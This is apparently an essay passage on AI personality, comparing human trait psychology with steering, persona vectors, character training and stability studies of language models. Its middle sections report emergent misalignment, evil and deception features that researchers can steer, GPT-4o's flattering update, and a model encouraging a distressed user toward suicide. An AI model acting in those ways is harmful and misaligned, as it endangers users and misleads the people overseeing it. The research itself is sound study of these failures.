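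Correlations often can't show whether a hidden trait produces two habits or one habit produces the other. If a hidden trait correlates at 0.6 with both party-going and talkativeness, and nothing else connects them, the two habits will correlate at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. But party-going could also produce a correlation of 0.36 by making people more talkative. Telling these apart requires changing one habit and seeing whether the other changes.

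| Reading | Why the acts go together | If a night job keeps Ana from parties for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause | One tendency produces them all | She is as talkative as ever elsewhere |
| Summary | No reason implied | No prediction |
| Network | Each habit supports the others | She gradually talks less elsewhere too |

If each of the five traits had its own common cause, that cause would unify the trait but not the whole personality. A network can have links between traits, so it is the easiest of the three to reconcile with Allport's idea of organisation.

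### Prediction without a common cause

Asendorpf calls the causal unity of broad traits an illusion. The narrower components of extraversion, which psychologists call facets, change differently with age, though they should develop similarly if extraversion were one cause. In five of the six facets, the part not shared with the others also appears to be mainly genetic.

Even statements within the same facet can also differ in how they relate to age. *Descriptive, predictive and explanatory personality research* (Mõttus, Wood and colleagues, 2020) describes a questionnaire on which older people were more likely than younger ones to take charge of situations but less likely to make others do things, although both statements belong to the assertiveness facet. Answers to single statements carried more than twice as much information about a person's age as the Big Five scores did.

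Asendorpf cites a 1959 study of psychiatric patients as an example of prediction without explanation. The thickness of a patient's file, in inches, predicted relapse better than the diagnosis or the staff's judgement. A thick file reflects long and complicated problems, but removing pages from it would not help the patient recover. Conscientiousness predicts a long life, and it may do so in the same way, because it includes many habits and only some of them help people live longer.

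Asendorpf made this argument in a discussion where other contributors defended broad causes. Anna Baumert and colleagues point out that one cause can have opposite effects by different routes. Extraversion might make people sociable, which helps them find a partner, but also domineering, which drives the partner away. If the two routes have effects of +0.2 and −0.2, extraversion will be uncorrelated with marriage even though it affects marriage by both routes. Riet van Bork and colleagues argue that even a total can be a cause. For example, the number of people on a train determines how long it takes to find a seat, regardless of how many of them are women.

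These replies show that broad traits could be causes, but not that the Big Five are. Van Bork's argument also depends on the parts being interchangeable, and for many outcomes they aren't. A trait score can still be useful for prediction even if nothing in the person corresponds to it, because prediction requires only that the habits occur together often enough.

### Looking for traits inside a model

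Nobody can directly increase Ana's extraversion, but researchers can do something like this with a language model. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which researchers can read and alter. A single number in a list rarely corresponds to anything recognisable, so researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each list as a sum of a few "features". Each feature is a fixed pattern of numbers drawn from a large stock. Researchers can strengthen a feature by adding its pattern to the activations or weaken it by subtracting the pattern, which is called steering.

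Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, applied the method to a model with 8 billion weights. For each Big Five trait, they used 500 pairs of short reactions, with both reactions in a pair responding to the same situation. In one pair, a boss is counting on the speaker to finish a project that day. One speaker organises the work to meet the deadline, and the other puts it off. Because both reactions share a situation, a feature that is active for only one of them probably doesn't concern bosses or projects.

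Candidate features had to be active in at least 80 more of the 500 reactions at one end of the trait than at the other. The researchers then steered the model with each candidate while it answered six open questions, and a language model and psychologists judged whether the answers shifted in the expected direction. The test was lenient, because a shift on one of the six questions was enough to pass.

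A feature could still be responding to particular words, so the researchers rewrote all the pairs with different vocabulary and grammar. The chosen conscientiousness feature was active in 347 conscientious and 31 unconscientious reactions before the rewriting, and in 349 and 20 after it. The neuroticism feature depended more on wording, and the gap between its two counts shrank from 274 to 151. The gap for openness fell from 132 to 95, not far above the minimum of 80.

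The researchers then had the model give advice on the scenarios from TRAIT, with and without steering. The table gives the percentage of usable answers in which the model chose an option typical of people high in the trait.

| Trait | Feature weakened | No steering | Feature strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 63 | 71 | 78 |
| Conscientiousness | 83 | 87 | 90 |
| Extraversion | 40 | 45 | 66 |
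| Neuroticism | 10 | 21 | 44 |
| Openness | 52 | 52 | 54 |

At least 94 per cent of answers remained usable throughout, so steering hadn't simply broken the model. Steering had substantial effects on extraversion and neuroticism but hardly changed openness. A persona prompt could shift openness between 40 and 62 per cent, so the model can evidently be more or less open, but this feature has little control over that trait.

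Steering also changed performance on tests of social skill. Strengthening an extraversion feature improved expressive skill but made the model worse at managing details. Strengthening a neuroticism feature impaired rule-following and, less predictably, improved the capacity for social warmth. Zhang and colleagues consider these patterns consistent with research on people, but that research is so extensive that many different patterns would also have seemed consistent with it.

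A single feature that changes advice in many situations comes close to being a common cause, but there are many such features. In a check on the method, psychologists accepted 138 of 723 candidate features, or about 28 per trait, although some of these may be the same thing at different stages of the computation. The TRAIT results also give each feature's effect only on its own trait, so they don't show whether the traits form an organised whole, for example whether making the model more extraverted also makes it less careful.

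### Persona vectors

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced a simpler tool in *Persona Vectors* (2025). Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*. Researchers prompt a model to be evil, for example, and then to be harmless. They average the activations in each case and subtract the harmless average from the evil one. The difference is the persona vector. If researchers add it to the activations of a model answering a question about a neighbour's lost wallet, the model becomes more likely to recommend keeping the cash.

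Persona vectors can also track the effects of training. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), Chen and colleagues found that how far a model moved along a vector during additional training correlated strongly with how much of the trait it then showed.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues studied when four such vectors emerged in OLMo-3-7B, whose developers have published copies from many points in its training. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22 per cent of the first training stage, and they still steered the finished assistant. The evil vector reached full strength early, while the humour vector was still barely effective at the end of the stage. In later training, imitating polite example answers reduced rudeness, but evil and flattery declined only when developers trained the model on preferences between answers. If traits can strengthen and weaken separately, they are at least partly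 independent.

Other results show traits moving together. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) reports that one round of further training shifted a model towards impoliteness by 2.4 standard deviations, apathy by 2.1, humour by 1.6 and evil by 1.5. These traits may have moved together only because their vectors point in partly the same direction. For example, if the vectors for impoliteness and evil had a cosine of 0.5 between them, moving the model 2 units along one would also move it 1 unit along the other. The paper warns that the named directions are readouts and not independent psychological assessments.

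### A narrow fault with broad effects

The most striking evidence that traits are linked comes from an experiment that Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025, summarised in Nadaf (2026), *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. After training on about 6,000 examples of insecure code, a model praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to programming. It did so in 20 per cent of answers to eight selected questions and 6 per cent of answers to a broader set of 48. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Later experiments produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and even unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.

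If a model's habits were unconnected, training one should not change the others. Many did change, mostly for the worse, which suggests that something connects them. That connection could be a common cause or a network. Ana's night job changes one habit directly, but training can adjust all of a model's weights, so it may have altered a shared cause because that was an easy way to make the model write bad code.

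Nadaf looked for a shared cause in a 14-billion-weight model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, before any harmful training. Nadaf gave the model identical answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the same speaker as careful. The differences in activations overlapped strongly across four unrelated fields. Nadaf then trained the model on bad advice while removing these shared directions from its activations. This reduced the share of broadly misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing the same number of random directions made no difference. Adding the shared directions to the original model raised misalignment to as much as 45.4 per cent.

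These results would be strong evidence for a common cause if removing the directions had not also prevented the model from learning the bad advice. It may have had no narrow fault to generalise from. Another result fits poorly with the idea that the model infers a malicious character. When Nadaf trained the model on insecure code, between 1.8 and 5.2 per cent of its answers were misaligned. When the same code came with an educational purpose, which should have made it innocent, the figure was between 4.5 and 8.0 per cent.

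Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, used sparse autoencoders to study four models. Harmful training strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Steering individual features could produce misalignment in up to 62 per cent of an aligned model's answers, or bring a misaligned model almost back to normal. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. The links between the traits may therefore come from fiction, where characters who deceive people also tend to want power over them.

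### Rival explanations

Why narrow training has such broad effects "remains contested", according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), and measured rates of misalignment depend on the judge and the threshold. One rival explanation is that the model learns to give bad answers to prompts that resemble its training data. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, using 12 combinations of model and harmful dataset. Before the harmful training, they measured how far the activations for each of 822 test prompts lay from the average for the training data. After training, the model's answers tended to be less evil for prompts that were further away, with an average correlation of −0.73.

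That figure describes averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, so the correlation for single prompts must be weaker. But other results point the same way. Switching the format of the training examples between advice and code, while keeping their content, cut misalignment by about half. Li and colleagues also tried to repair a model that gave misaligned answers 4.5 per cent of the time after training on bad medical advice. Removing the direction associated with that model's own misalignment reduced the rate to 1.3 per cent, but removing the direction taken from a model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3 per cent. Apparently, no single direction controls misalignment regardless of the training data.

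Li and colleagues also compared trained models with models that were only prompted to be evil. On average, the prompted models showed almost no relation between distance and evil, and the researchers conclude that harmful training doesn't install a general evil persona. The average is misleading, because the correlation was −0.66 in one prompted model and +0.69 in another. At least one prompted model behaved much like its trained version.

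Their findings do rule out a complete change of character that shows equally everywhere. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that the misalignment was broad but uneven, and could partly predict it from activations before the harmful training. But dispositions can be linked and still show unevenly. A man embittered by his job may be harsh with colleagues and still gentle with his children, and we wouldn't conclude that his bitterness is a set of unrelated habits.

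Harmful training may instead damage a model's ability to play any character well. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, had models answer questionnaires as 100 personas. On a Big Five questionnaire, GPT-4o chose the most extreme ratings 30 per cent of the time before training and 60 per cent after training on insecure code. After training on secure code, the figure was 27 per cent. Answers also became less repeatable, but most of that loss occurred with secure code too. This is more like a personality losing its detail than one organised character replacing another, although both could happen at once.

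The broad change may also be easier to learn, and *Knowingly Wrong* cites work by Anna Soligo and colleagues to support this. It also cites Jan Dubiński and colleagues, who found that some remedies remove misalignment on general tests but not on prompts that resemble the original training. A user could then find the assistant decent in most conversations and malicious in a few, which is hard to describe as one well-integrated character.

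### Training a whole character

Some developers try to produce an integrated character on purpose. Anthropic and OpenAI both train their assistants towards written descriptions of desirable traits, but they haven't published the full methods. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, published a method of their own and used it to give three small models 11 different characters, including a sarcastic, a loving and a malicious one. It has three stages:

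1. The researchers write a "constitution" of about ten statements in the first person, such as that the assistant enjoys gentle teasing.
2. A larger model answers many prompts while playing this character. Training then makes the small model favour such answers over its usual ones.
3. The small model writes 10,000 texts about its own character, such as an encyclopaedia-style biography, and 2,000 conversations with itself. The researchers train it further on these.

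To measure the result without a questionnaire, the researchers told each model to adopt one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", without saying which it had chosen. The model then answered an ordinary request, and a second model judged which trait the first had adopted. The researchers used 25,000 such choices to rate about 150 traits, in the way chess federations rate players.

Before training, the three models' rankings of the traits had an average correlation of 0.44. After all three were trained to have the loving character, it was 0.87. This shows that the method works, but it isn't evidence of integrity, because models that learn the same list of unrelated habits from the same teacher will also become more alike.

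The traits that declined are more informative. The constitutions described only what the assistant should be like, yet training also suppressed opposite traits, such as arrogance in the loving assistant. Some decline was inevitable, because in this kind of rating system one trait can rise only if others fall. But the traits that fell were natural opposites of those described, as expected if traits are connected. Training on the malicious constitution, which calls for advice that seems helpful but misleads, also had effects beyond conversation. The Llama model's score on a test of general knowledge fell from 67 to 54 per cent, though the Qwen model's score barely changed.

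The third stage apparently made the character more coherent. Maiya and colleagues gave the trained models a conversation that began with a reply from the original assistant, then asked for more. They used a classifier to identify the intended character from the next reply. It scored between 0.86 and 0.95 out of 1, compared with 0.66 to 0.84 for models that had skipped the third stage. The researchers acknowledge that using models as judges may introduce bias. The model that judged the trait choices was also the teacher, so it may have been identifying its own version of a loving assistant.

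### The same model in different languages

If a model's traits form an organised whole, they should stay similar when it is tested in different languages. Romero, Fitz and Nakatsuma (2024), in *Do GPT Language Models Suffer From Split Personality Disorder?*, gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, a ten-statement Big Five questionnaire in ten languages. They obtained 695 sets of answers across nine of the languages and none in Russian. Agreeableness differed most between languages. On a scale from 1 to 7, it averaged 6.1 in English and German, 4.0 in French and 3.2 in Spanish. The researchers concluded that such models don't develop a consistent core personality.

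The samples were very uneven, with 239 sets of answers in English and 24 in Catalan. Each trait score also depended on only two statements, one describing the trait and the other its opposite. A perfectly agreeable model would answer 7 to the first and 1 to the second, which gives a score of 7 once the second answer is reversed. If it misread the second statement and answered 7 to both, its score would be 4. Such mistakes could account for the French average, but not for all of the Spanish one.

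GPT-3 is now mainly of historical interest, and newer models vary in how much their profiles change with language. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) compared profiles in English and Chinese. The two profiles differed least for GPT-5.4 and more for Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2. Within one model, changing the language could raise one dimension and lower another, so the effect wasn't just a general shift towards positive or negative answers. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) scored dialogues instead of questionnaires and found no uniform difference between English and Japanese, although a few combinations of personality, role and style produced large differences.

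Models vary widely in how consistent their political answers are across languages. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), models voted on the same proposals in the four national languages of Switzerland. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four on 97.9 per cent of votes, Claude on 93.8 per cent and Mistral on 50 per cent. Mistral voted yes 17 per cent of the time in German and 82 per cent in Romansh, though it refused to answer 42 per cent of the Romansh questions. Votes aren't traits, but a model that reverses its opinions when the language changes is unlikely to have a unified character. This is no longer much of a problem for the better models.

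### From a steerable feature to an organised personality

The steering experiments don't establish that researchers have found a model's personality, because a feature that can change behaviour may not be what normally produces it. Similarly, wine makes Ben talkative, but Ana may be more talkative than Ben for reasons other than drinking. Researchers would also have to show that the feature is active when the model produces the behaviour without steering, and that removing the feature makes the behaviour disappear.

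Even then, the feature might belong to the range of characters the model can play and not to the assistant, since a model whose assistant is kind also has a vector for evil.

A direction that works across many topics is not unique to personality, because formality of style has one too, and nobody would call that a personality. When Nadaf used the same method to compare formal with casual speakers, the differences overlapped across fields even more (0.80) than those between reckless and careful speakers did (0.51). If researchers can adjust each of five traits without changing the others, this is evidence of five separate controls, which is nearly the opposite of an organised whole.

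Better evidence comes from experiments on emergent misalignment and character training, in which changing one disposition changed others as well. These results support the view that a model's dispositions are linked, though more loosely than talk of a single persona suggests. However, most of the links found so far lie on a single dimension, from kind and honest to cruel and deceitful. Allport meant a richer organisation, in which a person's curiosity, caution and sense of humour all affect one another. To test for this in an assistant, researchers could train it to be slightly more cautious, predict which of its other habits should change, and check whether those change and the rest don't.

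## Persistence over time

Developers can change an assistant's character in a single round of training, while people's characters usually change over years. Psychologists measure how much people change in two ways, which can lead to opposite conclusions.

### Keeping one's rank and keeping one's level

Suppose an observer scores the talkativeness of four people from 0 to 10 at age 20 and again at 60. The table shows two possible outcomes.

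| | At 20 | At 60, case A | At 60, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Cara | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Dan | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Ben | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Average | 5.5 | 3.5 | 5.5 |

In case A, all four people's levels have changed, because each has become quieter by two points. But Ana is still the most talkative and Ben the least, and the scores at the two ages correlate at 1. In case B, the average is the same as before, but the order has reversed and the correlation is −1. Psychologists use this correlation to measure rank-order stability, which is how well people keep their places in the order. They usually track levels by the group's average, which can hide large changes in individuals, as in case B.

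Real groups fall between these extremes. *Do students' personality traits change during medical training?* compared the scores of 244 medical students in their first and sixth years. Agreeableness rose by 0.72 standard deviations on average, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.50. Average extraversion hardly changed, but its correlation was only 0.55. Errors in the questionnaire partly explain this, but some students probably became more outgoing while others became less so.

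### How much people change

In 2000 Brent Roberts and Wendy DelVecchio combined 152 studies that had tested the same people more than once. They estimated that trait scores measured about seven years apart correlated at 0.31 in childhood, 0.54 in the college years, 0.64 at age 30 and about 0.74 between 50 and 70. People's ranking relative to one another seemed to keep growing more stable until late middle age.

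Older estimates of rank-order stability at some ages, especially old age, often depended on a handful of studies, and few of the questionnaires were designed to measure the Big Five. In *Personality Stability and Change*, Bleidorn and her colleagues (2022) used newer data from 178,503 people. They again found that stability increases during youth, but found little evidence that it increases after 25.

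Small yearly changes in personality add up. Replication Index's *personality over time a historic review* (2021), a blog post on early retest studies, estimates that scores one year apart correlate at 0.96. If each year's changes are unrelated to those of earlier years, the correlation over ten years is 0.96 to the tenth power, or about 0.65. The same rule gives 0.08 after 63 years. *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years* covered that interval and found no significant correlation between teachers' ratings of Scottish children and the children's self-ratings in old age. With only 174 people, the study was too small to distinguish 0.08 from zero, and the switch from teachers' ratings to self-ratings must also have lowered the correlation.

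Average trait levels also change with age. *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) combined eight long-running surveys with 166,971 participants in four countries. Between the ages of 15 and 90, extraversion fell by 0.78 standard deviations, openness by 0.54 and neuroticism by 0.40, while conscientiousness rose by 0.48 and agreeableness by 0.22. If extraversion scores are equally spread out at both ages, the average 90-year-old is less extraverted than about 78 per cent of 15-year-olds.

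Most people don't expect this. Wright and colleagues asked 887 Americans how much 25 characteristics change over a lifetime, and the respondents rated extraversion as changing least. They also expected conscientiousness to change less than self-esteem, although the net change in conscientiousness in the surveys was about twice as large.

Wright and colleagues also added up the changes from each year of age to the next, regardless of direction, which gave a total of 1.91 standard deviations for conscientiousness. This figure probably exaggerates the change, because random errors in the yearly estimates add to the total instead of cancelling out.

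Ana's personality remains hers however much it changes, because one body and one life connect Ana at 15 with Ana at 75. Similarly, when a brain injury changes how a man behaves overnight, his relatives may say that he is a different person, but he still owes his debts. Whether Ana has the same personality as before is a matter of degree. A description of her at 30 will probably still be useful when she is 40, but it may tell us very little about her at 90. For her personality to persist in the psychologists' sense, the description only has to remain useful over the shorter period.

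A language model has no body that would identify it as the same individual over time, so if an assistant's behaviour changes completely, it may be unclear whether one individual has changed or another has replaced it. How well its character persists also depends on the time scale, which can range from minutes between repeated questions to years between versions.

### Asking the same questions again

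Early results on repeated questioning were mixed. *Personality testing of Large Language Models* (2023) reported limited stability over time, while *Humanizing LLMs* (2025), a survey of the field, describes a study in which GPT-3.5 was nearly as stable as humans.

In *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave a Big Five questionnaire to 60 people twice, two weeks apart, and to four models 100 times each. They reported the correlation between the people's two sets of scores and the variance of each model's scores, which ranged from 1.4 to 11.9 on scales that run from 12 to 60. They concluded that the models were much less stable than the people.

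This conclusion doesn't follow, because a correlation and a variance measure different things. But the published figures are sufficient to calculate the models' intraclass correlations, which are comparable with the people's retest correlations. For extraversion, the variance between the four models' averages is 21.2, and the average variance within a model is 6.6:

21.2 / (21.2 + 6.6) ≈ 0.76

| Trait | People, two weeks apart | Four models, run to run |
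|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Agreeableness | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Neuroticism | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Openness | 0.86 | 0.87 |

The models did about as well as the people on this measure, but the comparison somewhat favors the models. Two of them were small and two were large, and the large ones scored far higher on self-reported agreeableness and conscientiousness. Differences that big are easy to reproduce. The people also had two weeks of experiences between the tests, while nothing happened to the models.

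Rewording the questions had a larger effect than repeating them. GPT-4o's conscientiousness score averaged 55.1 on the original questionnaire. It fell to 48.7 when the model had to complete sentences about itself with a word from "never" to "always". This drop is more than five times the standard deviation across repeated runs of the original questionnaire.

Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, studied such effects in 25 open models with 1 billion to 685 billion weights. They switched off random sampling in most experiments, so answers could vary only because the input did. They asked the questions one at a time, in 250 different orders, and kept the earlier questions and answers in the conversation. Answers to a given question varied less in larger models, but even in models with more than 400 billion weights, their standard deviation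 was above 0.3 on a five-point scale.

Tosato and colleagues suggest that current models may lack the architecture for consistent behaviour, but their data can't show that models are less stable than people, because they didn't put the questions to people in different orders. A standard deviation of 0.3 points in a model's answers to single statements isn't obviously large. One of their questionnaires has about nine statements per Big Five trait, so if the answers shifted independently, the trait score would have a standard deviation of only 0.3 / √9 = 0.1 points. People's answers to single statements vary too. If answers to a statement have a standard deviation of 1 across a group and correlate at 0.7 on a retest, one person's answers vary with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.7), or about 0.55.

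Keeping earlier questions in the conversation made the answers of models with at least 50 billion parameters vary less when questions were paraphrased, but made those of smaller models vary more. Only four models were in the larger group. Their answers may have varied less because they kept to the self-description they had already given. Asking models to reason before answering usually made their answers more variable. Tosato and colleagues think this is because a model produces different justifications each time, which lead it to different answers.

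### Long conversations

A persona can be stable from one conversation to the next and still change within each one. *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) had six models play patients and answer a standard questionnaire about symptoms. Across 50 separate conversations, the typical spread in scores was 2 to 4 per cent of the average for five of the models and about 8 per cent for the sixth. In a second experiment, five models had a neutral conversation of nine exchanges. The symptom scores of four of them rose as it went on, although nothing in the conversation called for the patient to get worse.

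Self-report questionnaires can also miss such changes. *Stable Personas* (2026) compared models' self-ratings with observers' ratings as conversations continued. Between the sixth and the eighteenth turn, self-ratings of strongly marked personas rose by 0.2 points on average, while observers' ratings fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points, depending on how the prompt described the persona. The models may simply have repeated their instructions when rating themselves, as Huang and Hadfi's characters could.

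The other participant in a conversation also matters. In *Can LLM Agents Maintain a Persona in Discourse?*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) gave pairs of models Big Five profiles and had them debate moral and political topics. How well judge models could recognise the profiles depended on which models were debating. But the judges rated whole debates, so a profile that faded halfway through would look much like one that was weak from the start.

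These studies concern personas described in a prompt. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) instead studies the default character. The researchers recorded the activations of three open models as they played 275 roles, such as consultant, pirate and ghost. Subtracting the average activations of the role-players from those of the default assistant gives the Assistant Axis, a direction that tracks how assistant-like each reply is.

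Other models then played users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns each. The tested models stayed close to the assistant end of the axis when helping with coding or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. Llama 3.3 70B eventually encouraged a simulated user in distress to think about suicide.

Lu and colleagues call this movement "persona drift", but the models seem to have been reacting mainly to the user's latest message rather than losing their character over time, as the term suggests. In their analysis, the content of that message accounted for between 53 and 77 per cent of the variance in where the next reply lay on the axis, but for only about 10 per cent of the variance in how far the reply had moved from the previous one. Such behaviour resembles an if-then pattern, in which the assistant is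 businesslike with programmers and less like itself with people in distress.

Researchers could test this by having the user return to a coding question after ten turns of therapy. If the model goes straight back to its usual position, its character has not weakened. Lu and colleagues point out that the latest message also depends on the earlier conversation, so their analysis can't completely separate the two explanations.

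A model was more likely to answer a harmful request the further its previous reply had moved from the assistant end of the axis, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. The kind of role also had an effect: a demon gave more harmful answers than an angel, though both were about equally far from the assistant. Lu and colleagues then prevented the activations of two models from falling below a typical assistant value on the axis. This reduced harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent on prompts that tried to change the persona, without lowering scores on tests of ability.

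### Starting a new conversation

A distressing conversation with a language model normally has no effect on the next one, which starts from the same weights and system prompt without the earlier text. In a person this would be severe amnesia, but people with severe amnesia can keep a recognisable character, so losing memories between sessions doesn't rule out a persistent personality.

Some products also store memories by saving notes about the user or passages from earlier conversations and adding them to the prompts of later ones. The model's weights stay the same, but it may behave differently because its input is different. If Ana asks for blunt criticism and the software saves her request, her assistant may still be blunt in later conversations, while Ben's, without such a note, stays polite.

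Stored memory can make an assistant more consistent for one user but less consistent across users. It can also prolong the effect of a single odd conversation. If that conversation leaves a note that the user enjoys sarcasm, the note may affect every later session until somebody deletes it. The assistant's manner may also change between sessions if the company rewrites the system prompt, even though the user has done nothing.

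### Whether frozen weights guarantee persistence

One could argue that a model's personality persists perfectly between releases because its weights don't change, whereas people change a little every year.

The argument is right about the file, but random sampling can still produce different replies to the same prompt. Turning sampling off usually helps but may not make the replies identical. Servers often process several users' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round during the addition, a different order can slightly change the result. If two words are almost equally probable, that change can determine which one appears in the reply, and the rest of the reply may then differ too.

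Even if engineers removed every such source of variation, identical replies to identical prompts wouldn't amount to a lasting personality. A program could, for example, convert each prompt into a number and use that number to choose a mood. The same prompt would always get the same mood, but an extra comma could turn a cheerful reply into a hostile one. Although the program never changes, it has no stable level of cheerfulness that would help anyone predict its reply to a new prompt.

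Real models are far more orderly than this, but Tosato and colleagues' experiments show a milder form of the same problem. The models' answers changed with the order of the questions, even with fixed weights and sampling turned off. Two real conversations rarely contain identical text, so in practice persistence depends on whether similar inputs lead to similar behaviour.

Frozen weights preserve a model's tendencies across all possible prompts. If users keep making the same kinds of request, the model's average behaviour will also stay the same, apart from chance variation. But it can shift when the requests change. A homework assistant, for example, will receive more requests from anxious students in the week before exams, and it may become less businesslike that week even though its weights are unchanged.

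### New versions

The weights stay the same only until the developer replaces them. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them and praised bad ideas. On 28 April OpenAI began to withdraw the update and restored an earlier version. It later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that limited flattery. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the other tests looked good.

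The name "GPT-4o" stayed the same throughout, so a constant name doesn't guarantee a constant character. If the assistant is the individual, the update changed it more in a day than most people change in a year. OpenAI then undid the change almost as quickly, whereas no one can restore an earlier version of Ana. A user who was away for those few days would have found much the same assistant before and after.

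In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o as an option in ChatGPT. Many users protested, some because they missed GPT-4o's warmth and regarded it as a friend. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, and kept it in ChatGPT until February 2026.

The protests are evidence that GPT-4o had a manner that its users recognised and that GPT-5 didn't reproduce, but they don't measure how different the two models were. The protesters were self-selected, and some may have been attached to particular abilities or to a way of working they were used to.

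Both of the psychologists' measures would be useful here. A developer could give each new version the same large set of realistic conversations, compare its average level of flattery with the old version's, and check whether the assistant has kept its rank among its competitors. If all developers reduce flattery at once, an assistant could keep its rank while its users notice a clear change, as in case A of the table.

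### What holds a personality in place

Several things keep Ana talkative. Her genes have some influence, since traits are moderately heritable, though Wright and colleagues warn that heritable traits can still change. Her DNA is nearly the same at 90 as it was at 15, but extraversion falls considerably on average over those years. She also has decades of practice at talking to strangers, and she has chosen surroundings that suit her, such as a job in sales and friends who expect her to lead the conversation. If she loses the job, she will still have her habits and friends, and she will probably look for another job that involves talking.

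An assistant on a company's servers has fewer things keeping its character stable. Its character depends on a file of model weights, a system prompt and the company's decision to keep using both. The assistant usually can't choose its users or refuse a new version. Its users have some influence because developers may train on their ratings, but the April 2025 update shows that such training can change a character as well as preserve it. A model that anyone can download is more secure in one respect, since people can keep running it after its developer loses interest.

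Developers can also try to carry a character over to new weights by training the next version on the same written description, or on conversations with the old one. Sun and colleagues' experiments with ChatGPT dialogues suggest that much of a model's manner would survive such training. The character would then outlast the weights that first produced it, if the developer wants to keep it.

How an assistant changes affects how far a user can rely on past experience with it. Ana's friends can revise their picture of her as she changes, because she usually changes slowly. An assistant may behave much the same for months and then change overnight, on a date the company chooses and may not announce.

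## Whether the word personality fits an artificial system

Suppose an assistant passes every test described so far. Users can tell it from its rivals, it keeps its rank from task to task, it reacts to circumstances in its own regular way, its habits belong together, and it behaves the same next month. Allport could still deny that it has a personality if nothing inside it has the organisation his definition requires. Funder's definition includes characteristic emotions, so anyone who accepts that definition would want to know whether the assistant has any. More behavioural tests won't settle these disputes, because people on both sides can agree about everything the assistant does.

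### Four answers

The simplest answer is that the word applies literally. If personality is a disposition to behave in certain ways, anything with the disposition has the personality, just as anything that dissolves in water is soluble, whatever its chemistry. Bergner's objection to treating personality as a hidden cause is compatible with this view. Biologists who study animals nearly hold it, because their usual definitions mention only behaviour. The best argument for it is that people already use trait words this way, as when Ana's friends call her talkative without examining her brain.

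Other researchers use the word in a restricted sense. *Evaluating and Inducing Personality in Pre-trained Language Models* introduces the term "machine personality" for personality-like behaviour that researchers can measure with questionnaires and short essays. It warns against concluding that models are human or conscious. This definition lets researchers measure behaviour without first solving a philosophical problem. However, readers may take the word "personality" to mean more than the definition allows.

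Shanahan and colleagues and Marks and colleagues would attribute the traits to a character the model plays rather than to the model itself. *Do Chatbots Exhibit Personality Traits?* (2025) reports an experiment consistent with this view. In May 2024 the researchers gave four chatbots a Big Five questionnaire ten times in English and ten times in Polish, and asked for answers according to "who or what you are". When asked whether the answers described it, a chatbot often replied that it had answered as a typical human might, and the researchers kept asking until it confirmed that it was answering as itself. The later answers from the two more advanced chatbots, ChatGPT-4o and Gemini Advanced, showed more emotional stability and conscientiousness but less extraversion and agreeableness.

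Neither profile is obviously the system's own. The later one may be another role, since a model that has to describe itself as a machine can draw on many stories about calm, diligent and unsociable machines.

The remaining answer is that the word doesn't apply, because only persons can have a personality or because personality requires feeling. Molchanova (2025), in *Is it possible for artificial intelligence (AI) to develop a personality?*, compares AI therapy programs with human therapists and concludes that AI lacks the subjective experience, emotional depth and self-awareness that a genuine personality needs. Therapy clients may well care whether a therapist's empathy is real, but that doesn't show that personality in general requires experience.

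The word "personality" may fit some of an assistant's traits better than others. Neuroticism involves feelings such as worry, so a system that feels nothing can't be high in it, however often it writes that it is worried, and can't really be low in it either. Conscientiousness could still apply to such a system, because finishing work on time doesn't require any particular feeling.

These answers are more compatible than they seem. Someone could hold both that an assistant has a personality in the restricted sense and that this personality belongs to the character. The main disagreement is about whether a system that shows the relevant behaviour still lacks something that personality requires. Researchers have had a similar argument about animals.

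### Rhinoceroses, cheetahs and octopuses

In Big Think's *The Philosophical Dog*, the psychologist Sam Gosling recalls that people resisted his early work on animal personality because they considered it anthropomorphic. He accepts that some anthropomorphism occurs. In one early study, his team used human measures because they had none designed for animals. Most researchers now use human measures for language models too.

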